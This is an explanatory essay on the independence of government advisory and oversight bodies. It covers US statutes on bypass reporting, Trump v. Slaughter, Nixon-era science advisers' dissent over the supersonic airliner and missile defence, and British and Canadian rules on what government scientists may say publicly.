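In 1982 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, objected to a law requiring the Federal Aviation Administration to send its budget and legislative proposals to Congress at the same time as to its superiors. In 1989 William Barr, then head of the office, advised agencies' lawyers to oppose similar clauses because they disrupted the president's supervision of executive officials. The 2007 act that rebuilt the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board required the privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress without prior comment from her superiors or the Office of Management and Budget. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in January 2008 that this clause could not constitutionally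 override the president's authority over such reports.

Defenders of bypass provisions reply that the Constitution requires the president to recommend measures but does not make him the only person who may. Under section 250, the agency must also disclaim any presidential endorsement, so Congress knows whose opinion it is reading, and the president can send a contrary opinion the same day. This addresses the risk of confusion but not the objection about supervision, since a disclaimer does little for a president who wants to stop a subordinate from reporting.

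In 1789 the First Congress required the Treasury Secretary to report to either house, in person or in writing, on matters it referred to him. The law did not require him to go through the president, but it also did not forbid the president to review his drafts. It is good precedent for direct reporting but weaker precedent for a ban on review, the part of the modern clauses that the Justice Department objects to most.

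No court appears to have ruled directly on the question. If a president ordered the SEC to clear its testimony despite section 250, the chair would have to choose between the statute and the president. Congress could subpoena the chair, but it has no quick way to make the executive obey the statute.

### Executive Order 14215

President Trump's Executive Order 14215, signed on 18 February 2025, brought independent regulatory agencies under closer White House control. They must submit significant regulations for White House review before publishing them, although the order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. They must also consult the White House on their policies and priorities and get clearance for their strategic plans from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB sets performance standards for their heads.

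The order also makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one does not mention testimony, so section 250 still applies. But in practice the order makes the section easier to avoid. A chair who must regularly discuss priorities with the White House can show it a draft without being formally required to, and will find it awkward to give Congress different priorities afterwards.

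The rule on legal opinions could matter more to a body like the privacy board, whose 2014 conclusion about telephone records contradicted the government's legal position. A member who reached a similar conclusion today could argue that a board's report states the board's opinion, not the position of the United States. The rule's wording supports that argument, but it would not stop the president from dismissing her.

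### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025, the president dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and the only other Democrat on the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, he could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld the same statute in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), reasoning that the FTC assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power.

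The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection against removal by six votes to three on 29 June. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote. He reasoned that the Constitution makes one person answerable for the executive branch, and that the president can answer only for officials he can dismiss. He cited the debates of 1789, when the First Congress treated removal as the president's own power. The Court also concluded that the modern FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies.

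On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In October the justices declined to hear an appeal by a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, according to Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026).

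The ruling concerns dismissal, and the Court did not consider whether Congress may ban prior review. The government can still quote the Court's description of officers as "envoys of the President, not his equals" against provisions that let a board bypass that review. Defenders of those provisions can quote Roberts's citation of Alexander Hamilton's argument that a single executive makes it easier for the public to discover misconduct by the people it trusts, since a report that the president cannot edit serves that purpose well.

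### Does protecting a report protect its author?

The bodies in this section have different combinations of protection.

| Body | Can the executive require prior review of what it sends Congress? | Can the president dismiss its members at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve governors | No, for testimony and views on legislation | No, after *Trump v. Cook* |
| SEC | No, for testimony and views on legislation | Probably, as the statute has no express limit |
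| NCUA | No, for testimony and views on legislation | Appeals court considering it |
| National Transportation Safety Board | No, and Congress gets copies of what it sends OMB | Statute says no, but *Slaughter* casts doubt on it |
| National Taxpayer Advocate | No, for two annual reports | The Treasury Secretary appoints and can probably dismiss the Advocate |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No express ban on review | Appeals court considering it |

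Protecting a board's testimony does not protect its members from dismissal. Section 250 has covered the NCUA's testimony for half a century, but in April 2025 the president dismissed two of its three board members. The two are now arguing for the same protection from removal as the Federal Reserve's governors, and the appeals court heard their case on the same day as the privacy board's (Foretek, 2026, *DC Circ. Weighs Fed-Like Shield For Fired NCUA Members*; Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

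A dismissed member cannot rely on the bypass provision in court, because the executive did not review her document. The First Amendment probably won't help her much either, because of *Garcetti v. Ceballos*.

Some evidence suggests that the clause still has value. Nina Olson, the National Taxpayer Advocate from 2001 to 2019, criticised the IRS in her reports every year, with no legal guarantee that she would keep the post. But a president has little reason to mind complaints about unanswered phone calls at the IRS. The clause has not been tested with an official whose reports threatened something a president cared about.

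The bypass provision also has some value because dismissal comes after Congress has the report, when firing the official can no longer suppress the contents and may draw attention to them. An official who is ready to lose her job can therefore publish one unwelcome report. Without the provision, she might lose her job and the report might never reach Congress.

A law that lets a board report without executive approval does not ensure that the board can issue its next report. In his first days back in office, the president removed three members of the privacy board, which left it unable to adopt reports as a board without his editing any of them. No one has shown that he removed the members because of anything the board had written, but the effect on what Congress hears is the same whatever his reason.

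This makes quorum rules a risky safeguard for a watchdog. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members before an agency acts, which would give the Senate some influence because it could refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Without a quorum, the president can't use a regulator's powers, but a watchdog can't issue reports either, which may be what the president wants. A law could avoid this by letting any remaining member publish.

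Dismissals can also jeopardize something the executive wants. The European Commission's 2023 decision allowing companies to send personal data to participating American firms depends partly on independent American oversight. According to Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026), European data protection authorities have formally asked the Commission to examine whether the FTC and the privacy board still provide that oversight. The decision remains in force.

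### Bodies that only investigate and advise

The *Slaughter* opinion does not settle whether Congress can restrict the president's power to remove members of a body that has no power over anyone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the law professor Gillian Metzger called some of its language "exceptionally broad", citing the statement that the president can remove his subordinates at will. That statement seems to cover advisers who work for the president.

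But Roberts also wrote that Congress may establish "independent agencies to assist it with its functions", as long as it does not "foist those agencies upon the President". All six justices in the majority joined that passage. In a later part, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, the opinion distinguishes the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may help Congress legislate. The Court declined to define executive power or rule on the status of officials who were not before it.

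The privacy board comes close to this exception, since it cannot regulate or punish anyone. But it advises the president as well as Congress, and its statute places it within the executive branch. In 2025 the appeals panel regarded its members as officers who report only to the president. Even if the exception covered them, they would still have to show that Congress meant to limit their dismissal. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, argues that the result could affect how other agencies operate.

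Congress expressly limited the dismissal of the safety board's members, and most of their work consists of finding the causes of accidents and making recommendations. But the board also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and *Slaughter* treats deciding cases inside an agency as executive power. The members might therefore lose their protection against dismissal because of this one small duty.

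The ruling applies less directly to ordinary members of federal advisory committees, who usually have no legal authority and so may not be officers at all. Congress has also rarely given them protection that a court could strike down. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court avoided deciding how far Congress may regulate the president's consultations with outsiders by reading the Federal Advisory Committee Act as not covering a lawyers' group that the president consulted on judicial nominations. Three justices thought applying the Act to the group would be unconstitutional.

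Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that an AI regulator would answer to the White House, like every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. That is probably right for an agency that can block a model's release, but less clearly right for one that only tests models and reports to Congress. Some writers, including Freedman in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, would leave much of that testing to private verifiers.

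Congress might protect the head of a testing unit inside a department by requiring a board to approve the head's removal. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) reports that the same appeals court accepted such an arrangement on 10 November 2026. Michael Abramowitz, director of the government broadcaster Voice of America, had refused a transfer to North Carolina, and the administration told him he was dismissed. A law passed to protect the broadcaster's independence required a bipartisan board to approve his removal. The president had already dismissed six of the board's seven members, so no working board could give approval.

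The judges upheld the law because the president could still remove the board's members, who could then remove the director. A president willing to appoint a new board and win Senate confirmation for it could therefore eventually replace the director. That delay might give an AI testing unit that publishes within weeks enough time to release its results.

Congress would be on the firmest legal ground if it placed the body in the legislative branch. Congressional leaders choose all 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which sends its annual report to Congress. An AI commission set up the same way could publish without the president's approval. The president would have a weak claim to dismiss its members, because he would not have appointed them and they would not exercise executive power. The commission could not order a developer to change or withdraw a model,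 and it would need a subpoena or another law to examine a model that the developer wanted to keep private.

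## What happened when presidential science advisers opposed the president in public?

No statute protected the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), so any president could close it. President Eisenhower brought it into the White House in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its members were part-time advisers, many of them physicists who had worked on radar or nuclear weapons during the Second World War. In 1969 and 1970 several current and former members publicly disagreed with President Nixon's administration about a supersonic airliner and a missile defence system. Nixon abolished the committee in January 1973, and people often describe this as punishment for the members' dissent.

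### The airliner and the withheld report

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to paying to develop a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. He told Congress that the project might need to be redirected or ended if the technical problems were too hard, if the aircraft could not make money, or if its sonic booms disturbed the public too much. By 1969 Boeing's design weighed 750,000 pounds, more than twice the original target. The expected boom during acceleration was 3.5 pounds per square foot, above Kennedy's limit of 2. His proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 to a nearby explosion.

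Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport program when he took office. A committee of senior officials conducted one, and its environmental panel reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. Nixon asked his science adviser, Lee DuBridge, for the other, an "independent assessment", and DuBridge convened a panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, a physicist and PSAC member. In March 1969 the panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support. On 23 September Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the program, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

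The dispute was about whether Congress, which had to approve the funding, could see advice that Nixon was free to reject. Representative Henry Reuss got the officials' review released that autumn, but the White House kept the Garwin report. On 3 April 1970 DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the programme. In May John Ehrlichman, a senior Nixon aide, refused to release the report because it contained opinions and recommendations prepared for the president.

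DuBridge had himself opposed the project, writing in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance. A year later Senator William Proxmire asked the members of the officials' committee whether they had changed their minds. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, only DuBridge had. DuBridge, who told one congressman "I am a soldier," now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the problems.

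Other officials cited advice that the public could not fully check. In August 1970 William Magruder, who ran the SST project, told a Senate subcommittee that there was no evidence the aircraft would cause significant environmental harm, and he called this the considered opinion of the scientists who had advised the government. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) noted that the officials' review had said nearly the opposite. They also described a later, publicly released advisory report, which found that noise suppressors could make the SST tolerable near airports. But no report explained how the suppressors, which weighed about as much as the aircraft's entire payload, would affect its performance.

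### What Garwin told Congress

Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned the report in public, and he appeared before three of them. He said that the Federal Aviation Administration had eased its specifications each time Boeing failed to meet them. He also said that an SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The SST's 125 decibels exceeded the 108 allowed for new jumbo jets by 17, which is about 50 times the sound power because every 10 decibels multiplies sound power by ten.

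He presented these as his own criticisms and supported them with public sources. He did not discuss the report, its recommendation or what his panel had told the president. Senators could easily guess what the panel had advised, since he had chaired it, so his silence did more to keep the report confidential than to hide its conclusion. But the rule was clear, and he kept to it in his letters to newspapers and his visits to congressmen who supported the project.

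Russell Train took a bigger risk because he was a full-time official. He had sat on the committee that conducted the officials' review, and by May 1970 he headed the White House Council on Environmental Quality. He told Proxmire's committee about the airport noise and warned that exhaust from a large fleet could damage the ozone layer and alter the climate. A Proxmire aide said people had until then dismissed the worry about the upper atmosphere as a scare story.

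The House approved the SST's funding by only 176 votes to 172 in spring 1970. The Senate rejected it 52 to 41 in December, and in 1971 both houses agreed to end the project, on which the government had spent nearly a billion dollars.

Garwin's testimony was one of several causes. William Shurcliff, a physicist in Boston, had been organising opposition to the sonic boom since 1967, and his league grew to about 4,000 members. Economists with views as different as Milton Friedman's and John Kenneth Galbraith's published statements against the project, and environmentalists made it an issue in the 1970 elections. *The Supersonic Transport* calls Shurcliff, who used only public information, perhaps the most effective of the scientists. The release of the officials' review in 1969 did not change that year's vote, which suggests that people also had to explain and argue the case to Congress.

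Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Advice and Dissent*, concluded from this and other controversies that public information and public activity by scientists had influenced the outcome much more than confidential advice. They campaigned for more openness and studied issues that had already become national disputes. When officials quietly follow confidential advice, there may be no dispute to study, so the book's sample probably understates what private advice achieves.

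### *Soucie v. David*

Gary Soucie, the executive director of Friends of the Earth, and a second citizen sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act. The government argued that the report belonged to the president, so DuBridge's Office of Science and Technology had no control over it, and that it was internal advice in any case. The trial judge dismissed the suit. Edward David had replaced DuBridge by the time the appeal was decided, so the case carries David's name.

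On 13 April 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the dismissal. The Act applies to agencies, so the court first had to decide whether the science office was one. Chief Judge David Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, acknowledged that an office which only advised the president might count as part of his staff. But this office was an agency because it also evaluated federal research programmes, a job that Congress had first given to the National Science Foundation. Evaluating the SST was part of its ordinary work, so the report was an agency record even though the president had asked for it.

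The court sent the case back for the trial judge to check the Act's exemptions one by one, rather than ordering the report's release. The exemption for internal memoranda covers advice and opinions, but it covers facts only where they cannot be separated from the policy discussion. The judge could read the report in private, delete the protected parts and release the rest. The court did not rule on executive privilege, because the government had never formally claimed it.

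The government released the report that August, 29 months after the panel gave its advice and several months after the SST program had ended. The release made the case moot (Environmental Law Reporter, *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*, 1971), so no court decided whether the president could have kept the report secret by claiming privilege.

In 1980 the Supreme Court adopted a version of Bazelon's distinction between advising the president and evaluating programmes, and the Trump administration relies on that distinction when it describes the Department of Government Efficiency as purely advisory. A president who wants to keep an AI panel's papers from the public therefore has a reason to limit the panel to advising him.

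Judge Malcolm Wilkey, whom Nixon had appointed a year earlier, agreed with the result but thought the lawsuit unnecessary. He wrote that Congress could call any member of the Garwin panel and ask for his views on the SST, and that the members were free to write articles or appear on television. The only thing they should not be asked was exactly what advice they had given the president. He cited Garwin's testimony as an example.

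Wilkey's opinion is the clearest judicial approval of what Garwin did, but it was only a concurrence, and he did not discuss whether a president could dismiss an adviser for doing the same. The opinion would not have fully satisfied von Hippel and Primack, who argued that hearing from well-known scientists was no substitute for publishing the technical basis of a decision so that others could check it. Wilkey's solution also depends on advisers being willing to appear, and few were.

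### The misreported missile review

In the missile debate, officials misdescribed what their advisers had told them, a problem that Wilkey's rule does not solve. In March 1969 Nixon decided to deploy Safeguard, an antiballistic missile system meant mainly to protect American missile bases from a Soviet attack. Many prominent physicists thought an attacker could easily defeat it.

Senator J. William Fulbright asked David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, which scientists outside the Pentagon he had consulted. Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and a former chairman of PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He explained at length why he thought the decision was unwise.

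The more serious case came in June 1970, when the administration wanted money for more Safeguard sites. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told senators that he had asked a committee of scientists to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would do what the department wanted. He recalled that more members had opposed deployment than favoured it, but the committee had still reported that the equipment would work as the department wanted. The senators asked for the report, but it was confidential.

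Two members of the committee, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the subcommittee's chairman. Drell said Foster's remarks implied recommendations "that in fact we did not make". Goldberger said the report had not supported the Pentagon's case. Both then testified against Safeguard, which Goldberger called "spherically senseless", meaning it made no sense from any angle.

The Pentagon released the report in July. The committee had concluded that the government could devise a more cost-effective way to defend the missile bases, and its members had not agreed on whether Safeguard would protect the population. Foster's claim might be literally defensible, since equipment can work and still be overpriced, but he had left out the finding on cost-effectiveness, which mattered most to people deciding whether to buy more of the system.

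Garwin had plenty to say about the aircraft without discussing his panel's advice, but Drell could not correct Foster without saying something about what the committee had or had not recommended. Strict confidentiality would have left Foster as the only person allowed to describe the report. Advisers rarely made such corrections. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, reports that advisers in the cases it covers directly contradicted officials only when an official had misrepresented them by name.

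The rules on clearance were also unclear in the missile debate. In December 1967 Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe gave a talk criticising an earlier missile defence plan, and the talk became an article in *Scientific American*. Bethe thought he needed permission, and recalled spending ten days on the phone urging defence officials to clear the talk. Garwin recalled submitting his for comment only and receiving guidance on what was classified, which he understood as a security review.

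### Did dissent end the committee?

The punishment theory is plausible. Nixon's officials expected advisers to be loyal, and advisers knew it. In a 1971 conversation between two former presidential science advisers, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, published in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, Wiesner said that people still thought it bad taste for part-time advisers to join a public debate, and that they had criticised Garwin for opposing the administration's position on the SST. Nixon also had reason to resent the dissent because he lost the SST vote.

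The timing fits less well with the explanation that Nixon abolished PSAC over its members' dissent. Garwin, one of the main dissenters, testified in 1970 but remained a member until 1972, and Nixon did not abolish the committee until more than two years after the testimony. In May 1971 the Stanford chemist John Baldeschwieler (1971) was still circulating the committee's planned agenda for the following months, which included unemployment among professionals and the National Science Foundation's plans for applied research. Nixon also did not punish Train, a full-time official who had done something similar, and in 1973 he put him in charge of the Environmental Protection Agency.

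The committee had also lost influence before Nixon took office. In 1967 President Johnson met the former presidential science advisers and the Pentagon's past and present research directors, and all but one of them opposed a missile defence system. His administration announced one anyway. Wiesner traced the tension to disagreements with Johnson over crewed space flight and the SST. He and Kistiakowsky spoke before PSAC closed, so its closure could not have shaped their recollections.

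Nixon's decision on Safeguard is the strongest evidence that advisers were excluded before they dissented. By the Pentagon's account to Fulbright, it consulted PSAC three days after the president announced the decision. Almost all the members opposed the system, and officials asked them to keep their views confidential. Some of the advisers who spoke in public had good reason to think that their private advice was being ignored.

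The abolition of the Office of Science and Technology also had an administrative explanation. In January 1973 Nixon sent Congress a plan to shrink the Executive Office of the President by abolishing the science office, the space council and the emergency preparedness office. The science office's duties went to the National Science Foundation, whose director, Guyford Stever, also became the president's science adviser. The plan came during a general upheaval, as Nixon had asked for resignations across the executive branch after his re-election.

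A wish for secrecy could also have been a motive, since *Soucie* had just let people sue for the science office's reports under the Freedom of Information Act. But moving the work to the National Science Foundation would not have prevented such suits, because the foundation is also an agency under the act.

Whatever its motive, the transfer weakened independent evaluation. Bazelon's opinion quotes the 1962 message in which Kennedy moved this work out of the Foundation, saying that it could not properly evaluate other agencies' programmes because it was at the same level as they were. Nixon put the work back. He still had other sources of scientific advice, and the appendix to *Advice and Dissent* lists the environmental council, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department's own advisers. But the Commission and the Defense Department ran programmes that an outside committee might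 have criticised, and the defence secretary's scientific advice came through the office that Foster had directed.

Public dissent probably made Nixon more willing to lose the committee, but the evidence does not show that it was the main reason the committee ended. The committee's earlier loss of influence explains at least as much. In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by statute, with Stever as its first director. A president therefore cannot simply close the office, but can still choose and dismiss its director.

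### Should an adviser resign first?

In the same 1971 conversation, Wiesner argued that a full-time official who wants to fight the administration's programmes should resign, according to The Harvard Crimson's text of his remarks. As Kennedy's science adviser, he had seen himself as the president's assistant rather than a representative of scientists, so he could not oppose the president publicly. Resigning protects the president's ability to consult people frankly and lets the public know who speaks for the government.

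Wiesner did not apply this rule to part-time advisers. He said the country would make worse decisions if they had to be silent on every issue. After the leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, he had come to believe that secrecy had harmed the nation more than complete openness would have.

Garwin defended himself by comparing an adviser to a lawyer, who can work for many clients as long as he does not use one client's information for another. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a lawyer who has advised one side of a dispute usually cannot switch to the other, and Garwin advised the president and then Congress about the same aircraft. Nixon could reasonably have felt that his own adviser was testifying against him.

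A better defence is that the president and Congress are not opponents in a lawsuit. Both act for the same public, and the SST could not continue unless Congress funded it. This also answers the argument that advisers should defer to the president because the whole country elected him. He had the right to decide what to propose, but not what expert opinion Congress could hear before voting.

Garwin's resignation would probably also have achieved little. His panel had finished its work on the SST, so he would have had to leave PSAC, and the president would have lost his advice on unrelated subjects. Garwin would still have had to keep the report confidential, and he could have said the same things to the senators the next day. A more compliant adviser might have taken his seat. The argument works better for someone like DuBridge, who spoke for the president every day. But even on Wiesner's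 view, loyalty allowed DuBridge to keep quiet or resign instead of telling a congressman that a report recommending termination was not highly critical.

*The Advisor's Dilemma* argues that advisers have a duty to tell the public about government policies that threaten health and welfare, and a duty to speak out when officials impede public debate by suppressing or misrepresenting information. The second duty is easier to accept, because the adviser only has to know what his own report said. The first requires each adviser to judge how serious a threat is, and some will get it wrong. The chapter replies that its authors knew of no adviser who had raised a false alarm, but this is weak reassurance because so few had raised any alarm at all.

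In November 1968 the chemist Kenneth Pitzer chaired a PSAC panel, which warned that large underground nuclear tests in the Aleutian Islands could set off earthquakes and tidal waves. The government kept the report secret, so Pitzer got permission from the president's science adviser to give his personal views in public. He kept his good standing and the public heard the warning. But the adviser could have refused, and the report itself came out only after a year, when a Senate committee forced its release.

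## What rules have later disputes over science advice produced, and have they held?

Members of Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had a written right to speak for themselves, whereas Garwin had relied on his own rule of keeping his panel's advice confidential. Under the council's code of practice, which the UK government revised in December 2007, members were "entitled" to speak or write to the media in a personal capacity. If the media identified them as members, they had to make clear that the view was not necessarily the council's. In October 2009 the Home Secretary dismissed the council's chair over a lecture he had given as a professor.

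### The dismissal of David Nutt

The council advises the government under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which sorts illegal drugs into three classes by harm, with the heaviest penalties for class A. Ministers rejected its advice when they decided in 2008 to move cannabis up to class B, and again in February 2009 when they kept ecstasy in class A. That month the chair, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, published an article comparing the dangers of ecstasy with those of horse riding. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, reprimanded him.

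In a lecture at King's College London in July 2009, Nutt described the risk of psychotic illness from smoking cannabis as "relatively small". The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited him, published an edited version on 29 October, and the next day Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to step down. "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy," Johnson wrote, as Corbyn reported in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (2009).

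Johnson defended the decision in the House of Commons, saying that a chair's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. He also complained that Nutt had started a debate in the national media without notifying the Home Office. He said the council's work was not the problem, because ministers had accepted 20 of its 21 recommendations on cannabis and 11 of its 13 on ecstasy. But the one cannabis recommendation they rejected was on classification.

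Nutt replied that advice and policy overlap, and that ministers who keep scientists out of the debate where the two meet "devalue their contribution to policymaking". For example, the Act ties a drug's class to its harm, so a professor who says that ecstasy is less harmful than its class implies is both reporting a finding and criticising the policy.

Johnson's better argument was that a chair "cannot avoid appearing to implicate the Council" in his comments. Garside replied for the centre, in *Open letter to the Home Secretary*, that the publicity and the paper had identified Nutt only by his post at Imperial College London. He acknowledged that the paper mentioned the council. Nutt may therefore have needed to notify the Home Office, because the 2007 code asked members to give the secretariat an early copy of any article relating to the council's work. But the code's remedy for confusion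 was a disclaimer, and Johnson could have asked for one.

Five members resigned in protest. The council (ACMD) described the events as "destabilising" in its next annual report. The government ordered an inquiry into how the council should operate, according to Corbyn's *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (2009), and began writing new rules.

### The British rules, clause by clause

Four documents have governed what council members may say. The first and third apply only to the council, and the second and fourth cover scientific advisory committees across government.

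| Rule | What members may say | Notice they owe | What follows if ministers reject their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's code, 2007 | Personal views, with a disclaimer if the media identify them as members | Report media appearances about the council's work and send the secretariat a copy of articles | No provision |
| Principles, 2010 | Their research, and their advice even where it conflicts with policy | The committee sets the publication date but discusses it with the government first | The minister normally meets the chair before deciding, and the government explains its reasons publicly |
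| Protocol, 2011 | No separate rule on personal views | The chair tells ministers before making public statements on substantive drugs policy | Ministers consult the chair and give written reasons before commenting publicly, and aim to respond within three months |
| Code for all committees, 2021 | Personal views, but nothing about the committee's operations or outputs | Tell the committee about interviews on its subject where possible | The chair takes the dispute to senior officials and may then explain the advice publicly |

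The UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010) gave advisers the broadest rights. They may deal with the media independently of the government, subject to normal confidentiality, if they make clear in what capacity they are speaking. The government must not criticise or reject a committee's advice before the committee publishes it. If the government makes advisers sign non-disclosure agreements, it should say so publicly.

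Although the rest of the document reassured scientists, they were more alarmed by a clause that forbids the government and its advisers to "act to undermine mutual trust". Officials had removed from the draft a line asking both sides to "work together to reach a shared position". Forty eminent scientists warned that the trust clause would expose advisers to "arbitrary sanction" by ministers even if they followed the code of practice, according to Corbyn's *'Mutual trust' a matter of principle for scientists* (2010). The Royal Society called the document a "good framework". The science minister, Lord Drayson, said the government's chief scientific adviser and his departmental colleagues had wanted the clause.

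The final text sets no penalty for breaking trust. But The Independent reported that a breach could lead to dismissal, and Polly Taylor, a veterinary anaesthetist, resigned from the council over what she called a "purely subjective judgement". Johnson could have used such a clause to justify dismissing Nutt, since he said he had lost confidence in him.

Johnson's successor as Home Secretary, Theresa May, agreed a separate arrangement with the council in November 2011. Under the Home Office's *Working Protocol between the Home Secretary and the Advisory Council*, the council publishes its advice when it presents it to ministers, unless there are pressing reasons not to. Examples include national security and the vaguely worded "protection of health or morals", but the council decides whether they apply. Any press officer the Home Office lends the council takes operational direction only from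 the chair or the chair's representative.

The protocol addresses Johnson's complaint about being surprised. The chair must tell ministers about a substantive matter of drugs policy before making a public statement on it, unless the council is formally considering the matter and already has a publication procedure. The chair does not need ministers' approval, and the protocol sets no minimum notice period, so a phone call on the morning of a speech would apparently be enough.

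But in 2011 Parliament also gave the Home Secretary more freedom over appointments by removing the legal requirement that the council include people from listed fields such as medicine, pharmacy and chemistry. The protocol instead lists relevant expertise to which the Home Secretary gives "due regard".

The UK government's current code for all scientific advisory committees (SACs), last updated in 2024, gives individual members less freedom to speak than the Principles do. Members may accept any media invitation, but in a personal capacity they "must not comment on SAC operations, outputs and any confidential discussion". They should support the committee's position once it is settled, though those who disagree can have a minority view recorded, under their own names if they wish. The code also reproduces the Principles in full, and these let advisers communicate their advice publicly. A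 member who discusses a published report could therefore cite the Principles, while a minister who objected could cite the ban on comment.

By this standard, Nutt's lecture would probably be a clearer breach today than in 2009, because he discussed the council's subject and referred to the council while speaking as a professor. He would be in a stronger position speaking as chair, since the code would let him explain the evidence in public if he had first taken the disagreement through the department's chief scientific adviser.

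Under the code, committees should also not publish advice or seek publicity during an election period, although they may keep drafting. They should use non-disclosure agreements only as a last resort and publish how many they have issued. The department should not make announcements on subjects relating to a committee's advice without clearance from its chair and members.

None of the four documents limits a minister's power to dismiss a member. An adviser who thinks a department has broken the Principles can complain to the department's chief scientific adviser and then to the government's, but neither can reinstate a dismissed member.

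### What ministers did with the rules

Johnson faced the first test within a week of the Principles' publication in March 2010. The council was preparing advice on mephedrone, a then-legal stimulant that newspapers had linked to several deaths. According to Chemistry World's *Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory*, members received the final report only hours before Johnson announced a ban at a press conference. The Principles require the timing of a response to "demonstrably allow for proper consideration" of the advice. Eric Carlin, another member, resigned over the rush. The earlier departures had also left the council short of chemists, so it had to rely on outside consultants for some of the science.

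Johnson agreed with the council's recommendation to control mephedrone but acted on it too quickly. The 2011 protocol handles such cases through temporary orders, which let the Home Secretary control a drug for 12 months while the council completes a full assessment. The council ordinarily has up to 20 working days to advise on a temporary order.

Ministers have also rejected published advice without punishing the people who gave it. In March 2023 the council recommended against bringing nitrous oxide (laughing gas) under the 1971 Act. The government announced a ban three weeks later, and it took effect that November. The council's chair, Owen Bowden-Jones, kept his post, and readers could compare the council's reasons with the ministers'.

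The more serious failure concerned who could join the council. In 2019 a Home Office minister blocked Niamh Eastwood, who ran the drugs charity Release, although her experience had impressed an interview panel. She obtained her file and found that officials had checked her social media posts on drug policy, Brexit and the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had wrongly treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal. One of her posts called a minister's letter to the council "utter BS". Alex Stevens, a criminologist who had applied to join partly because of the government's promises after Nutt's dismissal, resigned in protest. He said ministers had blocked two other applicants in the same way.

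The government answered that ministers decide on merit after an independent panel assesses the candidates, according to The Independent's *Home Office adviser quits drugs panel over 'political vetting' of applicants*. An appointing authority may reasonably check whether a candidate can work with officials, and Eastwood's language gave it some reason for concern. But posts on Brexit have no bearing on drug harms. Anyone who wants a seat on the council now has a reason to be careful about what she says in public, years before any speech code applies to her.

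Social media checks have since become a published step in appointments. The Home Office's *Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs Chair Candidate Pack* (2025) told applicants that officials would check the accounts of anyone the panel found suitable. The chair is unpaid, serves four years and must follow the 2011 protocol. The government may end the appointment early, and employment law does not normally apply.

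### Canada's approval rules for staff scientists

Britain's Principles do not cover government-employed scientists, who were the subject of a long dispute in Canada. Under Stephen Harper, prime minister from 2006 to 2015, federal departments required scientists to get approval from communications staff before answering journalists, and sometimes requests went to the minister's office. Environment Canada adopted its version in 2007. An internal analysis later found that media coverage of the department's climate science had fallen by more than 80 percent, and that reporters with same-day deadlines were asking for interviews less often.

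In 2010 Scott Dallimore, a geologist at the natural resources department, published a study in *Nature* of a flood about 13,000 years earlier. The minister's office approved his interviews after journalists' deadlines had passed. In 2011 the prime minister's department, the Privy Council Office, stopped the fisheries scientist Kristina Miller from giving interviews about her paper in *Science* on dying salmon. She spoke publicly that August in testimony to a judicial inquiry.

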